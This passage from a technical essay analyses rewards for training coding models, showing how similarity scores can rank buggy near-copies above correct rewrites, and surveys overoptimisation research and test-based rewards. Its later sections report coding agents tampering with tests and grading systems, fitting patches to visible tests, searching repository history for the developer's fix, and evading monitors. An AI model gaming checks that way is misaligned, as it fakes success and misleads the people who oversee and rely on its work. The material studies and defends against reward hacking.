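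The tree match in CodeBLEU is also a recall measure, and padding works on it in much the same way. Take the earlier reference, `return a if a > b else b`, and put one line in front of it:

```
return 0
return a if a > b else b
```

This program always returns 0, because the second line never runs. The tree match still scores it 0.75, because three of the reference's four subtrees match and only the one for the whole file doesn't. In a function with 40 subtrees, an extra first line would break the match for the file, the function and its body, leaving a score of 37/40, or 0.93. The data-flow match stays at 1. BLEU penalises the extra tokens but still gives the two-line program 0.76. The correct `return max(a, b)` scores 0 on both the tree match and BLEU.

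A policy can't copy the reference, because it doesn't see it during training. But it could write one answer and then add several other common solutions that never run, since any of them might contain subtrees that match the reference.

PPOCoder and SeCuRepair both use recall scores for trees and data flow, so their rewards leave some room for padding. PPOCoder limits this by running tests where they exist and penalising drift from the starting model, and SeCuRepair limits it by including BLEU, which falls as unmatched tokens accumulate. VeriSeek's tree score and SequenceMatcher are less vulnerable to padding because both divide by a quantity that grows with extra code. This argument rests on the formulas and doesn't show that either PPOCoder or SeCuRepair learned to pad its programs.

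### Imitating surface features

A model can also learn what reference code looks like without learning what makes it work. The best evidence from code training concerns this kind of imitation, and most of it looks like misdirected learning. On one benchmark, VeriSeek's training raised the share of designs that compiled more than the share that worked, and DHRCL's tree score raised similarity to the reference more clearly than it raised the pass rate. Both models still attempted the task and improved at it a little, but their rewards also gave credit for looking like the reference.

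SWE-RL's early tendency to edit every file is a less clear case, because it came from the training data and a test-based reward might also have produced it.

Code can have the right surface features but lack the required behaviour, even when the model has not been trained on similarity. *CONCUR* found 23 programs that ran in a single thread although the task required several. Of these, 19 were designed for use by several threads, but the main program never started any. One program kept vehicle locations in a data structure that many threads could safely share, but used it from only one thread. A reward for resembling the reference would give such a program credit for the data structure, and could score it above a working program that organised the task differently.

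Boilerplate, such as function definitions and loops, affects GRPO training only when some rollouts contain more of it than others. Solutions to entirely different problems averaged 0.17 on CodeBLEU and 0.71 on CodeBERTScore in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, so a program gets some reward just for being written in Python. But GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels out whatever boilerplate adds equally to every rollout.

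A similarity reward still changes a model when all its answers are correct. Suppose every program in a group works, but half score 0.9 for similarity and half score 0.5. GRPO gives the first half an advantage of 1 and the second half −1, so the model learns to prefer the reference's style. That may do little harm in itself, but it discourages other valid approaches. If the reward came from tests, all the programs would get the same score and the group would have no effect.

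### Memorised references

Reference patches for training mostly come from public repositories, and language models are pretrained on public code, so a model may have already seen the answer. Tests give equal credit to a remembered patch and a new patch that works. A similarity reward gives the remembered patch full marks and the new one less, so if both appear in the same group, training reinforces recall.

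The near-zero rewards in SWE-RL's exact-match experiment suggest that word-for-word recall was rare, at least for its version of Llama 3. Partial recall is harder to rule out. A model might have memorized which function the developer changed, or roughly what the fix looked like, and a continuous similarity score would reward that too.

The Qwen Team's model sometimes retrieved existing solutions while it worked, but its reward came from tests. Its behaviour shows that a capable agent will use a known solution when it can reach one, but not that a similarity reward teaches a model to recite solutions from memory. One way to check for recitation is to compare a model's gains on bugs fixed before and after its pretraining data was collected. If the gains came mainly from recall, they should be much smaller on the bugs fixed later.

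## Why optimising a similarity score widens the gap

For many proxies, the highest-scoring behaviour is something nobody wants. A similarity score is unusual because the reference itself gets the highest score, and the reference is correct. With a text score such as SequenceMatcher, only an exact copy of the reference gets full marks, although some tree scores also give full marks to a few wrong programs.

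A policy has no access to the reference and seldom reproduces it exactly, so what it learns depends mostly on how the score ranks inexact matches and on how well the policy can predict which of many correct forms the reference takes. The resulting behaviour matters most after training, when users ask for code that nobody has written before and there is no reference to match.

### How a bug outranks a rewrite

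Suppose a policy produces three rollouts for the task of returning the larger of two numbers. One is the reference, and the other two have the SequenceMatcher scores worked out earlier. The mean score is 0.84 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so GRPO gives these advantages:

| Rollout | Correct? | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return a if a > b else b` (the reference) | Yes | 1.00 | +0.8 |
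| `return a if a < b else b` | No | 0.96 | +0.6 |
| `return max(a, b)` | Yes | 0.55 | −1.4 |

Training makes the wrong program more likely and suppresses the correct rewrite.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't cause the gap to widen. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, as CWM's training did. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantages would be 0.16, 0.12 and −0.29, with the same signs and order as under GRPO.

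*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which score is higher, not by how much. If one rollout is the wrong program with the reversed sign and the other is the correct `max(a, b)`, the wrong one gets +1 and the correct one gets −1. For real bug fixes, most groups probably contain no exact match, since SWE-RL's exact-match reward stayed near zero.

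If the policy does sometimes write the reference, longer training can correct the mistake. Once `max(a, b)` has disappeared, a group might contain two exact copies of the reference and one program with the reversed sign. Their advantages are 0.7, 0.7 and −1.4, so training now makes the bug less likely. By then, though, the policy has lost `max(a, b)`, which was also a correct solution.

### Guessing the form of the reference

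Most tasks have several correct solutions, and the prompt doesn't reveal which one the reference uses. Training then favours the program $y$ with the highest average score over the possible references:

$$\bar{s}(y) = \sum_f P(f)\, s(y, f)$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that the reference takes form $f$, and $s(y, f)$ is the similarity between $y$ and that form.

Suppose the reference is equally likely to take any of four correct forms, and any two of these forms score 0.55 against each other. A policy that always writes the same correct form scores (1 + 3 × 0.55)/4, or about 0.66, on average. Now suppose that a wrong template, built from pieces common to all four forms, scores 0.8 against each of them. Its average is also 0.8, so training pushes the policy towards the template rather than any correct form.

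The 0.8 is assumed, and whether such a template exists depends on the task and the score. But any wrong program that averages more than 0.66 would have the same effect. With ten equally likely forms, that threshold falls to about 0.60.

The problem is smaller when the form is easy to guess. If one form has probability $p$, always writing that form gives an expected score of $p + 0.55(1 - p)$, which is higher than the template's 0.8 when $p$ is above about 56%. A project's conventions or a task such as translation can make one form that likely. For open-ended requests, the policy may learn to write the compromise, which doesn't help the user because it is moderately close to four programs but equivalent to none of them.

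### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its relationship with the goal, and each has a counterpart in similarity scoring.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. A rollout may score well because it is good, or because it happens to use the same variable names as the reference, and choosing high scorers selects for both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calculates the size of the effect when the score is true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. If the noise has three times the variance of the quality, a rollout that scores 0.4 above average is expected to be only 0.1 better than average. Quality still rises with the score in this case, but more slowly. *On Goodhart's law, with an application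 to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that when very large errors are common enough, pushing the measure further can harm the goal.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. In Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, CodeBLEU averaged 0.17 for solutions to different problems, 0.49 for equivalent programs and 0.97 for broken copies. A model whose score rises from 0.17 towards 0.49 may well be getting better at the task. Someone who saw only that range would conclude that higher scores mean better code, which is false near 0.97.

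In *causal* Goodhart, someone changes the measure without changing whatever made it informative. Programmers who know a project well tend to follow its naming conventions and write working code, so matching names are weak evidence of quality. If a trainer ran every output through a tool that renamed variables to fit those conventions, text similarity would rise but the bugs would remain, and matching names would no longer be evidence of quality.

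*Adversarial* Goodhart involves an agent whose aims differ from those of whoever chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known case is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story in which colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A coding agent rewarded for matching the developer's patch could find the patch in the repository's later history and paste it in. The patch would work, but the agent would have practised looking up answers, when the trainer wanted an agent that can fix bugs nobody has fixed yet.

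### What the unhackability theorem covers

Is there any similarity score that is safe to optimise without limit? Skalse and colleagues give a strict answer. Their test for a *hackable* pair of reward functions, described earlier, is whether two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exist for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the average rewards that a policy earns under the two functions. If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*, and raising one reward can never lower the other.

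Their main theorem concerns any set of policies that contains an *open set*, which is roughly a policy together with every policy that results from slightly changing its probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value or both rank all the policies identically. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because the set of those policies also contains an open set.

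The theorem applies even to a similarity score that always ranks correct programs above wrong ones. Such a score might give 1.00 to the reference, 0.55 to `max(a, b)` and 0.30 to the version with the reversed sign. A policy that always writes `max(a, b)` averages 0.55, and all its programs work. A policy that writes the reference half the time and the reversed-sign version half the time has a higher average, 0.65, but only half its programs work.

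To avoid this, the score would have to give all correct programs the same reward and all wrong programs the same lower reward, which would make it a measure of correctness rather than resemblance.

However, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies, provided that the policies don't all behave alike. The cleaning robot described earlier had a safe, incomplete proxy because it could choose only among eight fixed plans. A language model assigns probabilities to its outputs, so it isn't limited to a short list.

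A real network may not meet the theorem's condition. It has far fewer parameters than there are possible inputs and outputs, so it can't adjust every probability independently, and the policies it can represent don't fill an open set. The theorem also assumes a finite environment. These limits hardly matter for similarity scores, because a single pair of policies like the one above is enough to show directly that the score is hackable.

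The theorem doesn't imply that training will go wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since a training run may never reach the policies that the two rewards rank differently. The theorem also isn't specific to similarity scores. A test suite that misses one bug is hackable in the same sense, so the definition can't be used to choose between the two. Which reward is better depends on how large the errors are and how quickly training reaches them.

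### How performance rises and then falls

The classic measurements of this gap come from learned reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, then optimised language models against these proxies. Scores from the 6-billion-parameter model rose at first and then fell, while scores from the proxies kept rising.

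They measured how far each policy had moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting model, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the true score after reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. Larger reward models and more training data delayed or softened the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fitted methods without a separate reward model.

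A learned reward can improve with more data, but the formula for a similarity score is fixed. The most relevant evidence on similarity scores comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). OpenAI generated many summaries of each Reddit post and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, which counts overlaps with a reference summary. As the number of candidates grew, human ratings of the chosen summaries peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when OpenAI used a learned reward instead.

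ROUGE also became less useful as the models improved. It agreed with human raters about 57% of the time on summaries from a basic model, but only about 50% of the time, which is chance, on summaries from a model trained on human feedback. The second model wasn't trained on ROUGE, so gaming the score didn't cause the drop. Once most summaries were good, resemblance to one person's summary no longer helped to tell which was better. The same could well happen with code, though nobody has to rate code by taste, and a program that closely resembles its reference may be more likely to work than a summary that closely resembles its reference is to be good.

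A small calculation illustrates how a similarity reward for code could produce a rise and then a fall. Suppose a weak model writes irrelevant programs 90% of the time, correct rewrites 8% of the time and broken near-copies of the reference 2% of the time. These shares are invented, but the scores are Dristi and Dwyer's CodeBLEU averages: 0.17, 0.49 and 0.97. Trainers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to the KL divergence times a constant $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in the previous formula). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, gives the standard formula for the policy that maximises the score minus this penalty:

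$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting model, $s$ is the score and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and so strengthens the optimisation.

| Penalty | Irrelevant | Correct rewrite | Broken near-copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 54% | 17% | 29% |
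| $\beta = 0.1$ | 1% | 3% | 95% |

The share of working code doubles at first because training removes irrelevant programs. Then the broken near-copies, which have the highest score, take over.

If the model also wrote the exact reference once in a thousand attempts, strong enough optimisation would make the reference its most common output. But the reference scores only 0.03 higher than a near-copy, so the two would become equally common only at a $\beta$ of about 0.01. In this example, moderately strong optimisation causes the damage, and only extreme optimisation undoes it.

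### Stopping early and staying close

Since the harm grows with optimisation, one remedy is to optimise less. Skalse and colleagues recommend limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. The drift penalty limits the amount of optimisation, but it can't correct a wrong ranking. In the formula above, the odds between two programs change by a factor of $e^{(s_1 - s_2)/\beta}$. If the wrong program has the higher score, training therefore moves the odds towards it whatever the value of $\beta$, although a larger $\beta$ makes the shift smaller.

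Gao and colleagues found that the drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. For a given distance from the starting model, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warned that this result could depend on their training settings.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy reward. They represent each possible policy as a point in a solid with flat faces, and each reward function as a direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in roughly similar directions, moving in the proxy's direction raises both at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. For code, the policy reaches one such face when it stops writing irrelevant programs. It can then raise its similarity score only by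 replacing one kind of relevant program with another.

Across 30,400 measurements in small simulated environments, the true reward fell after an initial rise in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it needs an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, and if that limit is set too low, the rule is no longer guaranteed to work. The rule also tends to stop earlier than necessary, which lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

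Someone training with a similarity reward could estimate that angle by running a sample of programs, but this requires a working environment for at least some tasks. A simpler check is to run tests on a small held-out set and stop training when the pass rate starts to fall. VeriSeek's pass rate peaked around step 50, so a check like this would have found a better model than the one at step 150.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their approach on how well the proxy tracks the true reward in the starting policy's own behaviour. They require a positive correlation $r$ there, and they call the proxy hackable if fully optimising it leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. Measured in standard deviations, the gain in true reward is at least

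$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the gain in the proxy and $\chi^2$ is another measure of distance from the starting policy. With a correlation of 0.5, a proxy gain of 1 and a distance of 1, the true gain is at least 0.27. If the policy moves to a distance of 2 without gaining more proxy reward, the bound becomes −0.45 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

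Penalties based on $\chi^2$ are much harsher than KL penalties on outputs that the starting model would almost never produce. In a language-model experiment that tested both, the starting policy's true score was 16.37. Optimising without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.94. These results are strong evidence for using some penalty, but they don't settle which is better, because the gap between the two is smaller than the variation between runs with KL.

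Either penalty is better at preventing strange outputs than ordinary mistakes. A program with a reversed comparison sign looks like normal code, and a starting model may write it fairly often, so the penalty for writing it more often is small. With agents, a small change in the probability of one command can also lead to a very different state many steps later. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend limiting changes in the states an agent reaches as well as in the actions it takes.

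*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. It instead favours solutions where small changes to the policy have little effect on the reward, arguing that a learned reward is more accurate there. There is no similar argument for a text-similarity formula that scores buggy code above a correct rewrite.

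How far should a policy be allowed to drift? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of data behind a learned reward. If $M$ is the number of human comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Allowing more drift than $\log M$ supports therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted curve fitted well, although for the smallest proxies it was hard to distinguish from plain $\log M$. The ceiling rises slowly under either form, and under the square-root form 500 times as many comparisons raise it by only about 40%.

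Adding more merged patches gives the policy more tasks but doesn't correct a similarity reward, because the same formula scores every attempt and still favours near-copies of the reference. To correct this, the trainer would need several different references per task, or a different reward.

### When a weak proxy still helps

Similarity rewards can still be useful for a weak model, which makes many crude mistakes that a crude score can help to remove. SWE-RL improved on a model that had learned from worked examples, and PPOCoder's structural scores raised its pass rate on short Python exercises. Outside code, *BLEUBERI* (2025) calls BLEU "a surprisingly effective reward for instruction following" in its full title. Even in the invented example above, moderate optimisation doubled the share of working programs.

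Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, give a precise condition for a simplified case in which every program either passes or fails a faulty check. Let TPR be the share of correct programs that pass, and FPR the share of wrong programs that pass. Under GRPO, the direction of learning depends on the sign of

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The model improves if $J$ is positive and gets worse if it is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as predicted. Their theory also predicts that random errors change only the speed of learning, so a model trained on noisy rewards with a positive $J$ eventually does as well as one trained with a perfect check.

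That last prediction doesn't apply to similarity scores, because their errors aren't random. The same incorrect near-copies get high scores every time, so training can teach the model to produce more of them, which raises the false positive rate.

Turning the score into pass or fail can help, depending on the cut-off. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.4 passes both correct rewrites and broken near-copies but no irrelevant programs. $J$ starts at 0.98, and training removes the irrelevant programs. The other two kinds earn the same reward, so they can stay in their original ratio of 8 to 2, and up to 80% of the programs would work. A cut-off of 0.6 passes only the broken near-copies, so $J$ starts slightly negative and training makes the model worse.

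A weak proxy can therefore improve a weak model when three conditions hold. The model must already write some correct programs, because training can't reinforce programs the model never samples. Among its attempts at the same task, correct programs must tend to score higher than wrong ones, which is stricter than requiring a correlation across tasks or models. And training must stop, or switch to another reward, before high-scoring wrong programs become common.

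Trainers can check the second condition by running a few hundred of the policy's current programs and comparing their scores with their results within each task. They need to repeat the check as training proceeds, because the irrelevant programs that made the score informative at the start disappear first, leaving the programs that the score ranks least accurately.

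## Running the code: tests as the reward

An execution-based reward can often use the tests that come with a pull request. A trainer without tests can run the reference and compare its outputs with the new program's. Either way, a correct program can earn full marks no matter how little it resembles the reference. However, some wrong programs pass the tests, some correct ones fail, and capable agents sometimes pass without doing the task.

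### From pull request to reward

*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team turns a pull request into a reward:

1. Split the merged change into the fix and the tests that came with it.
2. Restore the repository to its state before the change, inside a container.
3. Write a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail.
4. Add the new tests to the faulty code and run the script, which must fail.
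5. Add the developer's fix as well and run the script again, which must now pass.

If the script gives the wrong result in either run, an AI agent revises it and tries again.

Suppose a pull request repairs the loop that returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. The developer adds a test requiring that [−3, −1] gives −1. This test fails on the old code and passes on the new code, so it detects the fix. An older test, requiring that [3, 1, 2] gives 3, passes on both versions and catches patches that break something else. During training, the model receives the issue and the faulty code and writes its own patch, which earns a reward of 1 if both tests pass and 0 otherwise.

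The two trial runs show only that the tests can distinguish the faulty program from the developer's. They don't show how the tests will score any of the many thousands of other programs that training produces.

The AI company Reflection builds its tasks in a similar way, according to its *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), and also makes tasks without a pull request. For these, an agent removes a substantial feature and its tests from a working repository, and the model has to write the feature again. The repository's other tests must still pass after the removal. The hidden tests for the feature must fail while it is missing and pass when the original code is restored. The original code is used as a reference only to check the tests.

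A plain pass/fail reward can train a good agent. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (July 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 4,500 repository tasks. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of tests within five minutes and 0 otherwise. After 200 training steps, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. SWE-RL scored 41.0%, but it relied on tests to help choose among many patches per issue. The two projects used different starting models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

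The pass/fail reward worked partly because the starting model already solved some issues, so its groups of rollouts often included a success. But an agent can stumble on a working patch and, instead of submitting it, edit other files at random until it runs out of time. Rewarding the whole run would reinforce the random edits too, so the DeepSWE team left out runs that hit a time or length limit before the agent submitted its work.

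### Running the reference and comparing outputs

A reference can also stand in for missing tests. *QiMeng-SALV* (2025) uses one this way for Verilog, where training datasets seldom include testbenches. A tool reads the reference design's inputs and generates random values for them. A simulator feeds these values to the reference and to five designs that the model wrote from the same description. An output signal counts as correct only if it matches the reference on every set of inputs.

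This method needs the same data as VeriSeek's structural reward, a description and a reference design, but it compares behaviour instead of syntax trees.

A hardware module often has several output signals, each with its own portion of the code, so a design can get some right and others wrong. QiMeng-SALV finds pairs of designs where one gets a signal right and the other gets it wrong. It traces which code feeds that signal, then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the model more likely to write the correct version of that code relative to the incorrect one. The table shows the share of single attempts that worked on two versions of the RTLLM benchmark.

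| Training | RTLLM v1.1 | RTLLM v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference designs | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Adding DPO, with only fully correct designs as the preferred ones | 57.4% | 57.1% |
| Also preferring partly correct designs, using their whole text | 55.3% | 55.9% |
| Also preferring partly correct designs, using only the code behind the compared signals | 62.6% | 62.0% |

Output comparison added 9.1 and 6.7 points on the two benchmarks even when it credited only fully correct designs, and crediting individual signals added about five more. The benchmarks have only 29 and 50 tasks, so five points is one or two tasks on the first and two or three on the second, but scores rose on both. VeriSeek's reinforcement learning had added 1.8 points on v2.0, though it started from a different model and used far fewer references.

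Random inputs can miss rare faults. Suppose a circuit compares two 16-bit numbers and gives the wrong answer only when they are equal. Two random 16-bit numbers are equal on average once in 65,536 draws, so the circuit would pass a thousand random tests more than 98% of the time. A proof that the circuit is correct would cover every input, including the equal pairs that random tests are likely to miss.

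Output comparison can also penalise a correct program for differing from the reference where the task doesn't specify the behaviour. For ordinary numbers, `return max(a, b)` always agrees with the reference `return a if a > b else b`, while the two wrong candidates disagree with it whenever the numbers differ, so output comparison corrects the ranking that the similarity scores reversed. But Python uses the value NaN ("not a number") for undefined results, and if either input is NaN, the reference returns `b` and `max(a, b)` returns `a`. Someone who asked for the larger of two numbers probably doesn't care about this difference, but a generated test that included NaN would fail the correct program.

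### Wrong programs that pass

Audits of SWE-bench Verified, whose tests come from pull requests, show the same difficulty. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) re-examined patches that three systems had written and the benchmark had accepted. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) gives the counts. Of 877 accepted patches, 68 (7.8%) failed when the researchers ran all the developers' available tests. A tool called PatchDiff then generated tests to compare each patch with the developer's, and found suspicious differences in 260 patches (29.6%). Of those 260, 215 had passed all the developers' available tests.

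The researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Sometimes the issue doesn't specify what should happen for the input that exposed the difference, and sometimes the developer's patch introduced the behaviour by accident. The share of wrong patches in that sample could therefore be from 29% to 95%.

Among the patches that were certainly incorrect, 36.4% were wrong because they made changes beyond the fix. A similarity score that penalises surplus code might have marked down some of these, but it would also mark down harmless additions.

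*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why wrong patches pass. In a coverage gap, the tests never run the relevant code. In a semantic blind spot, they run it but don't check the result closely enough. For coverage gaps, SWE-ABS traces which code a patch affects and writes tests that run it. For blind spots, it generates plausible wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. In the list example, a loop that starts from zero would be such a patch, and a test with a list of negative numbers would reject it.

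### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also demand details that only the reference would have. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

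- In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation that the task didn't require.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the task description didn't mention.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The sample consisted of problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed, since the sample alone contained 82 flawed problems.

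One task asked the model to make Pylint, a Python code checker, show type information in its diagrams. The developer's solution included a new function, `get_annotation`, and the tests imported that function by name. The task description never mentioned it, so a working solution with a different function name failed before any test of its behaviour could run. In another task, a pull request fixed three bugs and its tests covered all three, but the description given to the model mentioned only one.

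When tests enforce such details, resemblance to the reference affects the reward again. Suppose four rollouts all solve the Pylint task, but only one happens to call its function `get_annotation`. GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of 1.7 and the other three −0.6. Training then favours guessing the developer's function name, as a similarity reward would. The Qwen Team found tests in its own data that require a developer's typing error in the output, and these have the same effect.

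These tests also reward models for remembering tasks and their fixes. OpenAI found that each frontier model it tested could reproduce the developer's fix or exact details of the task's description for some tasks. On one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with a final human check found 200 broken tasks out of 731 (27.4%), while engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Some tests are too strict and others too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the pipeline's results.

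The best models pass 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score come from broken tasks. Some of these passes could come from weak tests or from models having memorized the original fix, so a high pass rate doesn't show that the tests are sound.

Neither kind of audit measures what Rad and colleagues found decisive for learning, the share of correct programs that pass minus the share of wrong programs that pass. PatchDiff's figures give the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which can be quite different from the share of wrong patches that are accepted. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patches pass, 32 of those are wrong, and all 600 that fail are wrong too. Then 8% of the accepted patches are wrong, but the tests accept about 5% of the wrong patches. To measure both shares in the difference, researchers need many correct and incorrect patches for the same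 task. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) collects such patches to evaluate model-written tests, starting from 1,144 repository tasks.

### Finding bad tasks before training

In a June 2026 study, the Qwen Team tried to remove flawed tasks from its training data. It built a judge, an AI agent that opens a task's repository, runs commands and reads the tests. The judge decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. The team ran the judge several times on each task and settled each answer by vote.

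The team used the F1 score to compare the judge with human labels. Given worked examples and the reference patch, the judge scored 90.8% on clarity and 81.2% on whether the tests matched the instruction. The second question is harder because the judge has to work out from the source code what the tests check. The reference patch raised recall on this question from 78.7% to 87.2% and lowered precision from 78.7% to 75.9%. A reference can therefore help evaluate a task even when the reward doesn't compare anything with it.

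Flawed tasks were much more common among those the model never solved than among those it solved often. A trainer who assumes that unsolved tasks are just hard may run many rollouts on tasks that almost no honest patch can pass. Training on the filtered data improved results on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, but results on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same.

### Suspect behaviour in the Qwen Team's agents

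Better tests don't show how an agent passed them. The Qwen Team therefore had an automated reviewer examine its model's runs on training tasks. The team had already removed later commits and restricted network access. A single run could show more than one of the behaviours below.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Of those, passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
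| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the grading system | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Not every run in the table involved cheating, since developers also search a project's history for legitimate reasons. But the frequencies are high enough to matter when training uses thousands of runs.

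Only the two behaviours that involve finding an outside answer had above-average pass rates. The Qwen Team thinks the others had low rates because its earlier precautions had made those shortcuts less useful. That may be right, but agents may also resort to tampering when they are stuck, so the low rates could partly reflect harder tasks. All the correlations between these behaviours and success are weak, ranging from −0.11 to 0.05.

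### Training with a monitor

The team then added a monitor to reinforcement learning. It checks the full record of each run, including commands, network access, opened files and edits, for known signs of a shortcut, such as opening the original pull request. A match lowers the reward for that behaviour. Periodically during training, an AI reviewer examines a sample of recent runs, focusing on those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If the reviewer keeps finding a new kind of shortcut, the team adds it to the monitor's list.

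The next table compares models trained without and with the monitor. A clean solution passes the tests without triggering the monitor, and a hacked solution passes the tests but triggers it. The last column is the sum of the two.

| Benchmark | Clean solutions | Hacked solutions | All that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% | 77.8% → 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% | 74.5% → 67.2% |
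| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% | 54.0% → 50.4% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.8% → 61.1% |

On test results alone, the model trained without the monitor looks better because it passed 7.7 points more often on average, but about 42% of its passes were hacked. Late in its training, its rate of clean solutions fell sharply while its pass rate could stay high. This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to exploit a test reward. Zhang's much smaller model showed no such trend on short exercises, but it couldn't browse a repository or look anything up.

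The size of the improvement is less certain, because the same monitor shaped the training and measured the result. If the model learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, successes that relied on it would count as clean. The 40.22% figure may also understate how often the unmonitored model could succeed without shortcuts, because an agent that opened the original pull request might have fixed the bug without it.

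The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model becomes more capable, so the checks must "co-evolve" with the model. Its results partly support this, since agents kept finding outside answers after the team secured the environments. But the experiment compared an updated monitor with no monitor, so a list fixed at the start might have worked nearly as well. The team also calls reward hacking inevitable under sustained optimisation, which is a stronger claim than Skalse and colleagues make in the work it cites.

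### Measuring how often models cheat

A monitor can penalise only the cheating it recognises. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests how well language models recognise it. The paper's benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. An AI agent wrote the sessions under instructions to make the cheating subtle, and software engineers checked them.

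GPT-5.2, the best model in this January 2026 test, scored 45% at telling cheating sessions from honest ones when it judged them one at a time, and 63% when it could compare several. The score averages the F1 for each class, so random guessing on an even mix would score about 50%. Models had particular trouble when spotting the cheating required understanding what the code was for. Newer models may well do better, but the result is a reason not to rely on a single judge reading one session at a time.

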